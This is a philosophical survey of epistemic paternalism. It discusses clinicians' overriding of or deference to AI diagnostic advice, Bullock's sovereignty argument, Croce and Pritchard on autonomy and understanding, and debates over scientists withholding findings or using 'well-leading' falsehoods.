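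The largest study, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026), followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Follow-up scans suggest that many overrides were mistaken. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, radiologist and AI agreed that 54 percent of the follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot. But some of the clots may have cleared in the meantime, and doctors choose which patients to scan again.

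The same study is evidence against the claim that people's reluctance is stubborn. Radiologists at first rejected 30 percent of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12 percent. The fall doesn't show that they became more accurate, and some individuals still rejected half of the AI's findings, but experience seems to have removed much of the resistance. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, in a review passage, concludes more generally that resistance to AI advice is neither universal nor stable.

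#### When the advice is wrong

Doctors can also defer too much. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI suggested a wrong diagnosis in 51 of 140 consultations, and physicians who saw the suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of them. Physicians without the AI made the error it would have suggested in 19 of 47 comparable consultations, and the difference could be due to chance. If physicians had been required to follow the AI, they would have given the wrong diagnosis all 51 times. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted them less on average than the correct ones.

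Specialists may gain little from advice that they are free to ignore. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists classified 24 images each, and their accuracy rose only from 63 to 65 percent when they saw an AI's advice. Correct advice raised it by 3 percentage points and incorrect advice lowered it by 7. Nine primary care physicians gained much more in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), where reviewing AI recommendations raised their adherence to clinical guidelines from 50.5 to 70.0 percent. But the sample was small, and following guidelines is not the same as being right. One of the nine rightly rejected the AI's advice to start a thyroid hormone before a confirmatory test.

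It is uncertain whether doctors who are free to overrule a good system improve on it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors working with AI made better diagnoses than doctors using conventional resources, but did not clearly do better than the AI alone. If this result holds more widely, letting doctors overrule the system will need a justification other than average accuracy, such as the seriousness of the errors they catch.

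### The two conditions

Ahlstrom-Vij offers two conditions for justified epistemic paternalism. The *burden-of-proof condition* requires would-be interferers to be able to argue from the available evidence that, very probably, "everyone does or will benefit" from the interference, compared with relevant alternatives. The *alignment condition* requires that their non-epistemic reasons, such as moral and practical ones, either also favour interfering or have no bearing on it. He holds that any interference that meets both conditions is justified. One that fails either condition might still be justified on other grounds.

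The word "everyone" makes the burden of proof heavy. Ahlstrom's dissertation had required only a net gain across the group, even if a minority ended up with less accurate beliefs. Jackson reads the later view as requiring good reason to believe that the interference will make nobody epistemically worse off and at least one person better off. A rare doctor who overrides the model only when it is wrong would lose accuracy under a strict mandate. The authority can reply that it knows nothing about this doctor except that she belongs to a group that usually benefits. That reply is weaker if the hospital's software records every recommendation and override, because the hospital could then check who overrides well. It would need many cases to do so, however, and 26 rejections by professors are too few to identify a professor who is good at overriding the model.

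The authority must also show that a mandate beats the alternatives, and the classic reviews can't show this because they compare models only with unaided judgement. One alternative is to give doctors feedback on their overrides, which hospital records now make much more practical than Ahlstrom-Vij supposed. Another is to give doctors some say over the model's output, since even slight control over an imperfect algorithm can make people less averse to it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) favours collecting the doctor's judgement and the AI's independently and then combining them. One of its data sets comes from an experiment in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 colonoscopy videos, first alone and at least two weeks later with an AI's advice. Combining judgements takes the final decision away from the doctor, so it may also be paternalistic, but it uses information from the doctor's judgement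 that a strict mandate would discard.

On present evidence, a general mandate fails the burden-of-proof condition. A narrow mandate might pass if it concerned a single question, the model had done well in the same kind of hospital, and doctors had kept overriding it even after feedback, in ways that harmed patients.

#### Why alignment instead of weighing

Ahlstrom-Vij rejects the view that an authority may interfere whenever the gains outweigh the losses, because it is often unclear how to weigh epistemic goods against other goods. For example, nobody knows how many correct diagnoses are worth a given loss of professional freedom. Under the alignment condition, an authority needs to know only whether each reason counts for or against interfering, which is usually easier to establish than how much weight it has.

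Many of the practical and moral reasons favour prediction models. Patients benefit from accurate diagnoses, and many models are quick to use. One that sorts possible heart attack patients by risk uses at most three yes-or-no questions. Dawes answered the complaint that a formula reduces patients to numbers by arguing that patients deserve the best available treatment, and that giving them anything less accurate cheats them.

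But introducing a model costs money, which is a reason against requiring doctors to use it. The dissertation weighed the cost against the benefits and exempted cases where the cost was clearly greater. Under the alignment condition, even a small burden counts against interfering, so a mandate might fail the condition because it required an afternoon of training. Ahlstrom-Vij concedes that a justified interference can fail the condition, but thinks this is unusual. Bullock objects that a person's claim to decide whether others may interfere always counts against interfering. A doctor's claim is weaker than most, because a diagnosis mainly affects the patient. But if there is any reason against a mandate, the conditions can't settle whether it is justified, and someone has to weigh the reasons for and against it.

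If doctors are overconfident, as the argument assumes, that might also lead them to consent to a mandate. A doctor who thinks her colleagues are biased but she is not might accept a rule for everyone in order to correct them, even though she thinks she doesn't need it. If she voted for the rule in advance, it would not be paternalistic towards her.

### Who may impose the rule

Croce rejects Goldman's demand for an expert, arguing that expertise is neither sufficient nor necessary for interfering. He imagines a distinguished mathematician who advises a student to work through a solved problem as if it were still open, then forgets her advice and blurts out the solution a week later. She knows the subject but fails to see what would help him most. He also imagines Emma, a recruiter who notices that her colleague Frank has developed a bias against women, so she removes the names from the applications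 she gives him. Emma can help Frank without special expertise, as long as she doesn't share his bias and pays some attention to how he thinks.

Croce next considers an *epistemic authority*, someone better placed than another person on some subject and sensitive to what that person needs in order to learn. This is closer, but still too weak, because an authority might give someone one good, such as the answer to a problem, while depriving them of a better one, such as understanding it. He therefore proposes a stricter standard, the *virtuous paternalist interferer*, who must meet three requirements:

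- She is better placed than the other person on the subject, if only because she lacks a particular bias.
- Her decision about how to interfere comes from the competent use of her own faculties, so that it isn't right merely by luck.
- She uses a wide range of abilities for helping less well-placed people, including intellectual empathy and practical wisdom.

She must also be able to judge whether other reasons permit the interference. If Emma knows that Frank is suspicious of his colleagues and that her trick will destroy his trust in her, she shouldn't use it. A health authority must likewise consider whether doctors who resent a mandate will keep reporting problems with the model. Croce extends his standard to institutions, which can have such virtues if the people who design their procedures have them. He adds that an institution interfering with thousands of people probably has to meet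 a higher standard than one colleague helping another.

An overconfident expert might pass this test. Suppose a statistician has built a good model, knows more than most doctors about prediction, sincerely wants to help them, and slightly overestimates how well the model will work in other hospitals. She is better placed than they are, and Croce's list of abilities doesn't include intellectual humility. The best reason to exclude her is that competent judgement and practical wisdom surely include knowing how far to trust one's own conclusions. But even if the standard excludes her, she will probably believe she meets it, just as an overconfident doctor believes she has spotted a broken leg.

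The premise that people overrate their own judgement also applies to those who require doctors to use prediction models. Officials may overestimate how many doctors need correction, and developers may overlook faults in their models. According to *Science communication paternalism and spillovers*, epistemic paternalism is justified only if the paternalist is in an unusually strong epistemic position, which most would-be paternalists are unlikely to reach. The burden-of-proof condition gives some protection, because officials have to produce evidence and can't rely on feeling sure. But they also choose which trials to trust and which alternatives to treat as relevant. By Ahlstrom-Vij's own reasoning, they should not decide whether their mandate is working. An outside body could compare hospitals under the mandate with similar hospitals where doctors can choose whether to use the model's advice,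 and end the mandate if doctors' diagnoses are no more accurate under it.

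## Telling people what they do not want to know

Bullock asks whether anyone may improve a competent adult's beliefs when those beliefs matter mainly to that person and the person would rather be left alone. She sets aside cases like those of jurors and doctors, whose beliefs matter mostly to other people.

One of Bullock's examples concerns Tay-Sachs disease, an inherited disorder that destroys nerve cells and usually kills in early childhood. Daphne is thinking of having a child and knows the child's risk of the disease may be as high as one in four. She agrees to a genetic test, which shows she doesn't carry the trait, so none of her children will have the disease. But before her doctor can tell her, she becomes pregnant and decides she no longer wants to know, preferring to take responsibility for her child whatever happens. She needlessly prepares for a sick child and grows more and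 more anxious. Bullock thinks the benefits of telling her most likely outweigh the harms.

In the other example, someone plays physics lectures to a sleeping person, with good reason to expect that she will absorb quantum mechanics. The sleeper has no interest in the subject, and knowing about it will not improve her life. Bullock thinks this is wrong, and that the sleeper could rightly complain even if she had wanted to learn quantum mechanics.

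Both interferences would give someone true beliefs without her consent. If Daphne accepts the one-in-four estimate, she already has a credence of 0.75 that her child will not have the disease, so the test result can add at most 0.25 on Goldman's measure, while the sleeper would learn an entire branch of physics. If accuracy were what mattered, the case for the lectures should be stronger. Telling Daphne seems more acceptable because it would relieve her.

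### If true belief matters because it makes life better

Bullock asks why better beliefs are valuable enough to justify interfering. Ordinary paternalists hardly need to defend the value of wellbeing, because almost everyone agrees that it matters, and the dispute is over whether it matters more than freedom. Epistemic paternalists could also appeal to wellbeing, by saying that true beliefs help people to live well or are part of living well.

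But this turns epistemic paternalism into a kind of ordinary paternalism. If true belief matters because of what it adds to a good life, it would be arbitrary to allow interference for its sake but not for the sake of other things that add to a good life. Bullock compares this restriction to approving of paternalism only when it improves people's teeth or helps them sleep. She admits in a note that the comparison is a little facetious, since true belief matters to much more of life than teeth do, but the restriction would still be arbitrary.

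A defender who accepts this must also accept that it is sometimes permissible to deceive people for their own good. Bullock mentions American officials who warned that marijuana creates "crazed killers" and that crack cocaine is instantly addictive. There is some reason to think these warnings did more harm than good. But if they had kept people healthy and done no other damage, someone who values true belief for its benefits could not have objected to them merely because they were false.

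Doctors have relieved symptoms with sugar capsules, saline injections and sham operations. Bullock believes these treatments work only if the patient is deceived. True information can also harm patients, because some develop side effects only after hearing that a drug may cause them. An inflated opinion of oneself may protect against depression, so a paternalist who cares about wellbeing might have reason to leave that bias alone or encourage it.

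A defender could reply that a placebo deceives the patient about a single capsule and leaves her other beliefs intact. Bullock answers that the defender would have to explain why a false belief is worse when it affects more of a person's other beliefs. That doesn't seem very hard to explain, since a false belief about a capsule seldom leads to others, while people who catch officials lying about marijuana may stop listening to them about heroin. But this is a reason to count the harms of a lie more carefully, and some lies will still do more good than harm.

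In *Epistemic Paternalism and Political Normative Epistemology*, Pang (2024) objects that Bullock's account of flourishing is too narrow. If being a capable inquirer is itself part of a good life, a patient given a placebo loses something even when it works. This makes useful falsehoods harder to justify but doesn't rule them out, because relief from severe pain may matter more than an accurate belief about a pill.

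Someone who only wants to defend health warnings on cigarettes can accept all this, because the warnings still save lives. It is a bigger problem for anyone who defends the warnings on the ground that they give people true beliefs, because accuracy no longer justifies anything by itself. The reasoning that supports an accurate warning would also support an exaggerated one if it saved more lives.

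### If true belief matters in itself

A defender could instead hold that true belief is worth having whether or not it makes life go better. That would distinguish epistemic paternalism from ordinary paternalism, but the defender would have to show that true belief is valuable enough to justify overriding a person's decision about her own affairs.

Ahlstrom-Vij's alignment condition permits an interference only if no moral or practical reason counts against it. Bullock argues that *personal sovereignty*, a person's claim to decide whether others may interfere in her own affairs, always counts against interfering with a competent adult for her own good. Telling Daphne her result would override a decision about her own pregnancy, so the condition forbids it, however much relief it would bring.

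Ahlstrom-Vij could deny that sovereignty matters, but Bullock thinks this is as radical as denying that wellbeing matters. He could instead say that sovereignty matters but other things can outweigh it. Then someone has to do the weighing, which the alignment condition was meant to avoid.

Bullock thinks earlier writers overlooked this problem because they were discussing a different kind of autonomy, in which people rely only on their own senses and reasoning and take nobody's word for anything. Nobody could live like that, and it isn't an attractive ideal, so Ahlstrom-Vij concluded that losing this independence was no serious objection to interference. Bullock agrees that the ideal is poor, but sovereignty doesn't depend on it. A patient may believe everything her doctor says about her heart and still want to decide whether to hear the result of a genetic test.

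Sovereignty covers only decisions that mainly affect the person who makes them, and even Daphne's decision may affect her partner and the people who care for her. Davies (2020), in *The right not to know and the obligation to know*, argues that patients may have an obligation to learn about their health when their ignorance would burden others, including a publicly funded health service. But they may still have a right not to know, which they hold against medical professionals. Even if Daphne ought to ask for her result, it doesn't follow that her doctor may tell her against her wishes.

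#### Weighing knowledge against sovereignty

Bullock designed the sleeper's case to compare knowledge directly with sovereignty. The lectures do not improve the sleeper's wellbeing, so the only reason in favour of them is the knowledge she gains. Bullock finds it intuitive that the sleeper's sovereignty matters more than this knowledge.

A defender who disagrees has to say what else can outweigh sovereignty. It would be very strange to hold that knowledge can but happiness can't, and Bullock doubts that anyone believes this. If both can, helpful lies are again permissible unless knowledge also outweighs happiness when the two conflict. It is even harder to believe that knowledge outweighs happiness than that it outweighs sovereignty. The defender could avoid permitting helpful lies by approving only of interferences that improve both a person's beliefs and her wellbeing. But then even a seat-belt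 law would be unjustified, since it saves drivers' lives without improving their beliefs.

This part of the argument depends heavily on a reaction to one example, and the intrusion and secrecy in that example might explain the reaction. People would also object to someone secretly playing them music all night, which has nothing to do with knowledge. Few would object to a poster about quantum mechanics in a railway station, although it might teach something to passengers who have no interest in physics. Perhaps the difference is only that passengers can look away. But if much of the sleeper's complaint is about intrusion and secrecy, we learn less from her case about how much knowledge is worth.

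Bullock herself calls this objection important but "not a devastating" one, and leaves it to defenders to say how much true belief is worth. In a note she considers allowing an interference only if it fits the person's own informed goals. That would rule out teaching physics to someone who has no interest in it, even deep down. It would also bring the truth-based defence much closer to the consent-based one, because the justification would depend on what the person would want on reflection as well as on what is true.

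### Interference that makes people more autonomous

In *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*, a reply to Bullock, Croce (2020) argues that sovereignty is only one way of understanding personal autonomy. He takes two accounts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. On the first, autonomy is sovereignty: people have a territory of their own, like a country, that nobody may enter uninvited, even to prevent them from harming themselves. On the second, autonomy is a condition people can be in, which requires the ability to make rational choices, the opportunity to act on them, and traits such as self-discipline, reliability and good judgement.

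Croce treats autonomy in this second sense as a matter of degree, so an interference can override someone's decision and still leave her more autonomous. He thinks this gain in autonomy can justify the interference, even if it also makes her less happy.

His main example is Sarah, who grew up in a small community where everyone she knew believed conspiracy theories about the CIA and nobody showed her evidence against them. She moves to a city and befriends Mary, whom she explicitly asks not to talk about the government or the CIA. Mary overhears a phone call between Sarah and her family and realises what kind of community Sarah comes from. She invites Sarah to dinner and shows her evidence against the theories, along with articles on how groups can shut out information.

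Croce thinks Mary is justified. Sarah believed she was directing her own life, but she had seen only a narrow range of possibilities. She can now ask who kept the other evidence from her, and start to develop the judgement she lacked. The discovery may damage her relationship with her family and make her life worse overall. Croce replies that Sarah can at least choose freely how to manage her own wellbeing.

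This account supports Bullock's verdict on the sleeper, since knowing quantum mechanics would not make her better at running her life. Its implications for Daphne are less clear. The test result would help her plan, but nothing suggests that she lacks good judgement, and she has thought about whether she wants to know. Croce approves of telling someone in a similar case. A bone marrow donor asks not to hear about side effects, and the doctor, knowing that the donor is a hypochondriac, tells him afterwards that all went well. But the benefit there seems to be mostly peace of mind, which any ordinary paternalist would count as a benefit.

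#### Who is competent to refuse?

Croce raises an objection to his own argument. Bullock limited her argument to people who are competent to make decisions about their own inquiry, which excludes young children, for example. If Sarah needs Mary's help to become autonomous, she may not have been competent to refuse it, in which case Bullock's argument doesn't apply to her.

Croce thinks that the line between competent and incompetent people is blurred anyway. He again imagines a student working on a mathematics problem, but this student doesn't know that it has been solved. The student is an adult, but he can't yet judge whether he would learn more from struggling with the problem or from reading the solution. Croce also returns to the biased recruiter whose colleague removes names from job applications. The recruiter doesn't know that he is biased, so he can't make an informed decision about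 whether he needs help. (The applicants' right to fair treatment might justify removing the names in any case.) Croce is happy to conclude either that he has justified some interferences with competent adults, or that these adults are not competent and Bullock has no objection.

He probably shouldn't be. If having one-sided information shows that someone is incompetent to refuse more information, sovereignty protects hardly anyone whom a paternalist would want to correct. Sarah has a job and a home, and she told her friend clearly what she didn't want to discuss. Many people have heard only one side of some political question, and by that standard they too would have a weaker claim to be left alone.

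Mary's interference also seems acceptable partly because it is mild. Sarah can change the subject or go home. Suppose Mary had locked the door until Sarah had read every article. This would have taken away Sarah's freedom for an evening but might have made her more autonomous for the rest of her life. Croce's argument doesn't explain why locking her in would be wrong. It needs a limit on the means of interference, and respect for people's sovereignty is the obvious source of one.

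### From true belief to understanding

Pritchard suggested in 2013 that epistemic paternalists should aim at more than true belief. He observes that something can be good by the standards of an activity without being good in any wider sense. A remarkable memory for trains makes someone a good trainspotter, but that is no reason to restrict anybody's liberty. Veritists therefore have to show that true belief is good in a way that can be weighed against freedom. Pritchard thinks they can make a case for this, but that the case for understanding is much better.

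Pritchard gives the example of a child whose house has burned down. If a parent tells the child that faulty wiring caused the fire, the child will know the cause, but won't understand why the house burned down without grasping how faulty wiring can start a fire. Pritchard argues that understanding is an achievement because it always takes either considerable skill or overcoming a serious obstacle. A life in which every success came from luck or other people's efforts would be poorer, so achievements have ethical value, and so does understanding.

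Aiming at understanding rather than just true belief changes which interferences are worth making. A parent might direct a child to a good source and show her how to use it instead of giving her the right answer. Sometimes the two aims conflict. Suppose a piece of evidence would make someone doubt several truths, but she can't properly understand her situation without it. Someone who cares only about the number of her true beliefs would hide the evidence, while someone who cares more about her understanding would let her see it. Pritchard adds that people who understand their options can make better use of their freedom, so an interference that restricts their autonomy now might increase it later. Croce's reply to Bullock develops a similar idea.

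In *Can Epistemic Paternalistic Practice Make Us Better Epistemic Agents?*, Fratantonio gives two examples of interference that makes someone's beliefs more accurate but does little else for her. Peter is so afraid of spiders that he always believes there are none around, even when surrounded by webs. His friend Jane removes the webs and then the spiders. Peter's belief is now true, but only because Jane has changed the house to fit it. Jenny believes whatever she reads, fantasy or history, so her parents leave her only history books. She gains knowledge of history but remains just as gullible. Fratantonio concludes that such heavy-handed methods can produce true beliefs and even knowledge but are unlikely to make anyone a better inquirer, and is more hopeful about gentler ones.

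Understanding can more plausibly compete with sovereignty than true belief alone can. But Pritchard explains the importance of understanding by its place in a good life, and Bullock's objection applies to anything that matters for that reason. If understanding is only one part of a good life, a paternalist may sometimes have to sacrifice it for another part, such as freedom from pain. So defenders of epistemic paternalism gain a weightier goal but still have no general objection to helpful lies.

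The wider goal also doesn't help much with Bullock's own cases. Daphne would learn one fact on her doctor's word, which is hardly an increase in understanding. The sleeper might wake up knowing a lot of physics that she can't explain, and then the lectures would have failed. If they somehow did give her understanding, Pritchard would have to weigh it against her freedom, and he offers no general way to do that.

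### Beliefs implanted from an encyclopaedia

In *On Veritism. Pritchard's Defense*, Sosa (2021) describes a more extreme version of the sleeper's case. Big Brother brainwashes people into believing everything in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, all of which happens to be true. Sosa thinks there would be something deplorable about this even from a purely epistemic point of view, although people would gain a great many true beliefs.

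On Goldman's measure, the brainwashing would be a great success, because it would give people a credence near 1 in the true answer to thousands of questions. A veritist who simply adds up such gains has to welcome its effect on beliefs, and can object only on moral grounds.

Sosa explains what is missing by treating judgement as an attempt to get something right. Success is better than failure and competence is better than incompetence, but succeeding because of competence is better still. A quiz show contestant can be satisfied with a lucky guess, but an oncologist making a diagnosis aims to reach the truth through skill. People brainwashed into believing the truth have not reached it through their own abilities.

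Sosa was responding to Pritchard's *In Defence of Veritism* (2021), which argues that caring about truth doesn't mean caring equally about all truths. Suppose that behind one door is a deep truth about the universe, and behind another is the twelfth item on a café menu. Anyone who loves the truth will open the first door, because the deep truth gives a better understanding of the nature of things. Pritchard rejects Goldman's version of veritism because it treats true beliefs as something to maximise, whatever they are about.

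In a reply to Sosa and other critics, published under the same title, Pritchard first imagines that someone offers people knowledge of the whole encyclopaedia at the click of their fingers. He thinks this would be very desirable, though they would understand less than if they had studied the subjects properly. But unlike in Sosa's version, people gain knowledge instead of mysterious convictions, and they can accept or refuse the offer. Some of its appeal may come from their consent.

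Pritchard then returns to people who wake up with beliefs they can't account for. He doubts that anyone would keep such beliefs, but supposes for the sake of argument that they do. He says they are in one respect better off than people who lack the beliefs, but that they have little grip on reality while they have no idea why they believe what they do, and that they ought to start checking. He concludes that Sosa's case counts only against veritists who want as many true beliefs as possible.

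Pritchard (2024), in *Understanding and veritism*, goes further, arguing that to care about the truth is to want to understand. Greco (2021), in *Pritchard's case for veritism*, had objected that a good inquirer values knowledge and justified belief for their own sake, not just as ways of reaching the truth. Pritchard answers that people care about knowing the truth because they care about the truth, much as a chef tastes the food because she wants it to be delicious.

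On a truth-only view, then, implantation need not be the ideal, but it is still better than ignorance. That is awkward, because the realistic alternative to implantation is often ignorance. Most people will never read an encyclopaedia, and the sleeper will never study physics. Pritchard can explain why it would be better for them to learn in some other way, but he needs a moral objection such as Bullock's to explain why Big Brother should leave them alone if they won't.

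Pritchard's version of veritism also makes success harder to measure. He concedes that he can't define a grip on reality precisely, and proposes to start from what an intellectually virtuous person would want to know. An official can find out whether a campaign has led more people to answer a question correctly, but to learn whether they understand the subject better, she would have to see how well they explain it and apply it to new cases. Ahlstrom-Vij's burden-of-proof condition would therefore be harder to meet.

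### Should Daphne's doctor tell her?

We can escape Bullock's dilemma while conceding the least by admitting that true belief usually justifies interference only through what it contributes to a person's life. Accuracy is then no longer enough by itself, and some lies may be justified. In Croce's reply, better beliefs can still count in favor of interference when they make someone unhappy, but only if they make her more autonomous, and the reply needs a separate limit on how far others may go. Pritchard makes the goal more worthwhile but doesn't show when it outweighs a refusal. None of these positions shows that a reliable gain in accuracy is enough to justify interference.

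Daphne's doctor can still appeal to her wellbeing, but that argument for telling her is weaker if it has to serve as a rule for other patients. Suppose that a clinic ignored such refusals whenever the test result was good. Once patients knew about the rule, those who heard nothing would infer that they carried the trait. These are the patients with the most reason to avoid knowing. Keeping the rule secret would work only until somebody found out, and telling everyone their results would frighten the carriers who had asked not to know. It may be better to respect every refusal, even though Daphne would suffer unnecessarily.

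Asking what Daphne would agree to doesn't help much. She would surely be glad to hear the result if she knew that it was good, but then she would already know it. If the doctor asked whether she wanted to hear only good news and she said yes, she could infer bad news from his silence. He could, however, ask all his patients at each appointment, in the same words and whatever their results, whether they still preferred not to know. If Daphne changed her mind, he could tell her with her consent.

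## Scientists who leave out findings in order to be believed

Scientists who speak to the public about climate change can't ask each of their millions of listeners what they want to know, as Daphne's doctor can ask her at the next appointment. Listeners' mistakes also affect other people through the policies they vote for, which weakens Bullock's argument from sovereignty. But under the truth-based defence, a scientist who leaves out findings to win people over must still show that those people end up with more accurate beliefs.

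McKenna, in *Persuasion and Intellectual Autonomy*, cites a finding that 97 percent of climate scientists think human activity is a major cause of climate change. In a 2019 American study, about six in ten people thought humans were mostly responsible for climate change, and only about one in five knew how strongly scientists agree. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks this kind of gap creates a conflict for democracies. Responsible policy should rest on the available science, but democratic policy also needs broad acceptance, and on some issues a large minority rejects the science.

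### John's argument against full openness

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John denied that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, open, honest or transparent. He starts from how people learn from institutions such as the IPCC, the international panel that assesses climate science. *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (Figdor 2023) reconstructs his argument as one in which a listener has to accept two premises. The first is that scientific institutions work well enough that, when they make a claim, the best explanation is that it meets scientific standards. The second is that she should accept claims that meet those standards. Climate sceptics usually reject the first because they suspect political or financial motives.

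If this is how people learn from institutions, the private beliefs of individual scientists don't matter much. A spokesperson may properly announce a consensus she doubts, and she should keep quiet about a hunch that nobody has reviewed.

John argues that openness can do harm because many people misunderstand how science works. They may think dogmatism is always a fault, although a new theory often needs stubborn supporters until the evidence comes in. His central example is a set of emails between climate scientists that became public in 2009, just before an international summit. One described a "trick" used to "hide the decline". Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, mentions eight separate investigations and concludes that the emails showed nothing like corruption or fraud. Most of the controversy seems to have come from people misreading how scientists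 talk among themselves.

Listeners may also mistake a scientist's honesty about uncertainty for incompetence. John keeps honesty as the default but lets scientists depart from it to get people to believe what is in their epistemic interest. He calls this "well-leading", as opposed to misleading. In his example, a shepherd sees one wolf but shouts that a pack is attacking, because the townsfolk would ignore a single wolf. They then correctly believe that the sheep are in danger. A climate scientist would do the equivalent by giving an estimate more precise than the data support.

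John does rule out "wishful speaking", in which scientists communicate poorly established claims for some purpose other than improving people's beliefs. Figdor thinks that wishful speaking and the shepherd's cry are both wrong because they treat people's beliefs as mere means, in the shepherd's case as a means to saving the sheep. John could reply that the townsfolk are at least right about the danger. But they are wrong about the number of wolves, and anyone who stays at home to protect her own animals from the rest of the pack is acting on that false belief.

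### Framing a message and suppressing evidence

McKenna defends a milder approach that uses "marketing methods". Better science education may not be enough. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, conservative Republicans who knew more science were slightly less likely to think that humans were the main cause of climate change. A likely explanation is that people interpret information in ways that protect their political convictions. Telling them that scientists agree can help, but van der Linden and colleagues found that misinformation presented alongside the message largely cancelled its effect.

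One marketing method is to reframe the issue. Presenting climate change as a challenge for new technology makes opponents of regulation more willing to accept that action is needed. Another is to choose a messenger who shares the audience's values, because people often prefer such a person to a better-qualified stranger. Communicators can also "prebunk" a misleading argument by refuting it before people meet it elsewhere. For example, they might explain that human carbon dioxide emissions are small compared with natural ones but still put the natural carbon cycle out of balance.

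McKenna argues that careful use of these methods need not damage people's ability to make up their own minds, though overuse might. According to Bernal and Axtell, McKenna defends the methods elsewhere by arguing that people are not ideal reasoners, so proposals for improving their beliefs should rest on evidence about what persuades them. That evidence is open to dispute, and a writer on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere urges readers not to take too seriously the claim that rational persuasion fails with people who reject mainstream science.

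Most of this leaves the audience's evidence intact. In *Science communication paternalism and spillovers*, the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi argues that suppressing evidence that conflicts with people's values is paternalistic, but framing an issue to fit those values isn't. Prebunking even adds information. The distinction is less clear if, as Jackson holds, changing how people weigh evidence counts as interference, though a single well-chosen phrase would probably be too slight to matter.

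Leaving things out is harder to classify, because every speaker has to do it. Joshi imagines a technical literature that supports two claims, A and B. The researchers publicise only A, because they want the public to reach a further conclusion that happens to be true. He counts this as interference. To avoid interfering, they would have to give a *representative summary* of the evidence, one that lets people make up their own minds about whatever questions interest them. They need not mention B every time they speak, but the public must be able to find it without much difficulty. Joshi admits that some cases are unclear, such as a report that states B in footnote 38. Still, anyone who must be brief, including an AI assistant answering a question, can use his standard to distinguish summarising the evidence from steering people towards a conclusion.

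#### Useful falsehoods

In *Educational Falsehoods*, Lepoutre (2025) builds on John's view and defends some falsehoods that the audience doesn't recognise as false, because they can educate people. A map that shows the whole Earth in one colour for each year misrepresents regional temperatures but makes the overall warming easier to see. The greenhouse metaphor explains trapped heat in familiar terms, though it makes the process look faster than it is.

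Lepoutre's most controversial example is a scientific panel that hides its disagreements. Suppose most members expect climate change to raise sea levels by about the same amount, and one member, who expects a much larger rise, lets the majority's figure stand as the panel's position. People tend to treat disagreement among scientists as a sign of bad science, so hiding it may lead them to believe, correctly, that strong evidence supports the majority's estimate. But an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall would want to know about the larger estimate.

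The economist Dani Rodrik, whom Moore quotes, says that economists do something similar. In seminars they disagree about the effects of trade agreements, but in public they leave out their doubts to avoid giving "ammunition to the barbarians".

### Masks, emails and public trust

Lepoutre recounts that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Anthony Fauci, then director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, deliberately downplayed how well masks work. Fauci later explained that he did this partly to avoid a mask shortage among health workers. Anyone who believed the original message ended up with a less accurate view of masks. Since the purpose was to protect supplies, this was not epistemic paternalism, and it seems to break John's own rule against wishful speaking. Lepoutre also has qualms about it.

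The case is still relevant to paternalists because the public found out. By October 2020 Fauci was facing heavy criticism, and some commentators concluded that scientists must never shade the truth. It is hard to say how much the statement itself reduced trust, since Americans were hearing many other conflicting things about the pandemic at the time.

*Lying increases trust in science* concludes that openness about good news raises trust in science and openness about bad news lowers it. A scientist who hides bad news may therefore keep more of the public's trust than an honest colleague, at least until someone exposes her. But the truth-based defence requires that the public's beliefs become more accurate, and trusting scientists has that effect only when they deserve the trust. The paper treats its finding as a problem and recommends teaching the public that science is fallible.

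Moore explains that well-leading can't work if scientists announce it, and that it works only on people who already trust them. Where people are suspicious, as many are about climate science, it is unlikely to help and may well do harm. The emails of 2009 support both sides. Readers misunderstood the "trick", as John says, but in other messages scientists refused to share data with a critic and discussed a way around freedom-of-information requests, which people could dislike without having a mistaken picture of science.

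Figdor adds that scientists now compete with many other sources to be believed, so a suspicious listener can go elsewhere, and openness is one way to win her back. Newspapers face the same competition, and some now explain how they check their reports and why they have not named a source. In *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, Kelsall also rejects John's view of what experts owe the public.

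John might reply that most people can't judge the inner workings of science however much they see. Moore agrees, but points out that people seldom judge alone. They rely on journalists, elected representatives and campaign groups who have looked more closely. These outsiders can also improve the science, as AIDS activists may have done when they challenged researchers' ideas about how to run clinical trials. Scientists who hide their disagreements from the public also hide them from these outsiders.

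### Mustard, Peacock and the missing fact

Joshi's main objection is that withholding evidence on one question can damage a person's beliefs on another. He calls this an *epistemic spillover*, by analogy with a factory whose pollution harms people who never bought its products. The objection would apply even if nobody ever discovered the interference and autonomy did not matter.

He illustrates it with a murder mystery. Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green. Wadsworth's fingerprints were on the weapon, he had no alibi, and Green was about to report him for insurance fraud. Mustard also knows that Scarlett left the mansion on the evening of the murder, and that she and Green had gone through a bitter divorce. Peacock knows about the divorce, and Mustard expects her to give it too much weight, so Mustard tells her about the evidence against Wadsworth but not that Scarlett was at the mansion.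 Peacock correctly concludes that Wadsworth did it.

But Peacock knows, as Mustard doesn't, that Scarlett works for an insurance company and has large gambling debts. Neither fact proves much by itself. If Peacock had also known that Scarlett was at the mansion that evening, she would have realised that Scarlett was involved in Wadsworth's fraud. Mustard has led Peacock to one important truth but, by not mentioning Scarlett's presence, has kept her from discovering another.

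By Goldman's measure, this could leave Peacock worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hearing everything would have given her a credence of 0.6 that Wadsworth was the murderer and 0.8 that Scarlett was involved in the fraud. After Mustard's edited account, her credences are 0.9 and 0.2. She has gained 0.3 on the first question and lost 0.6 on the second, so Mustard has improved her beliefs overall only if the murder matters more than twice as much as the fraud.

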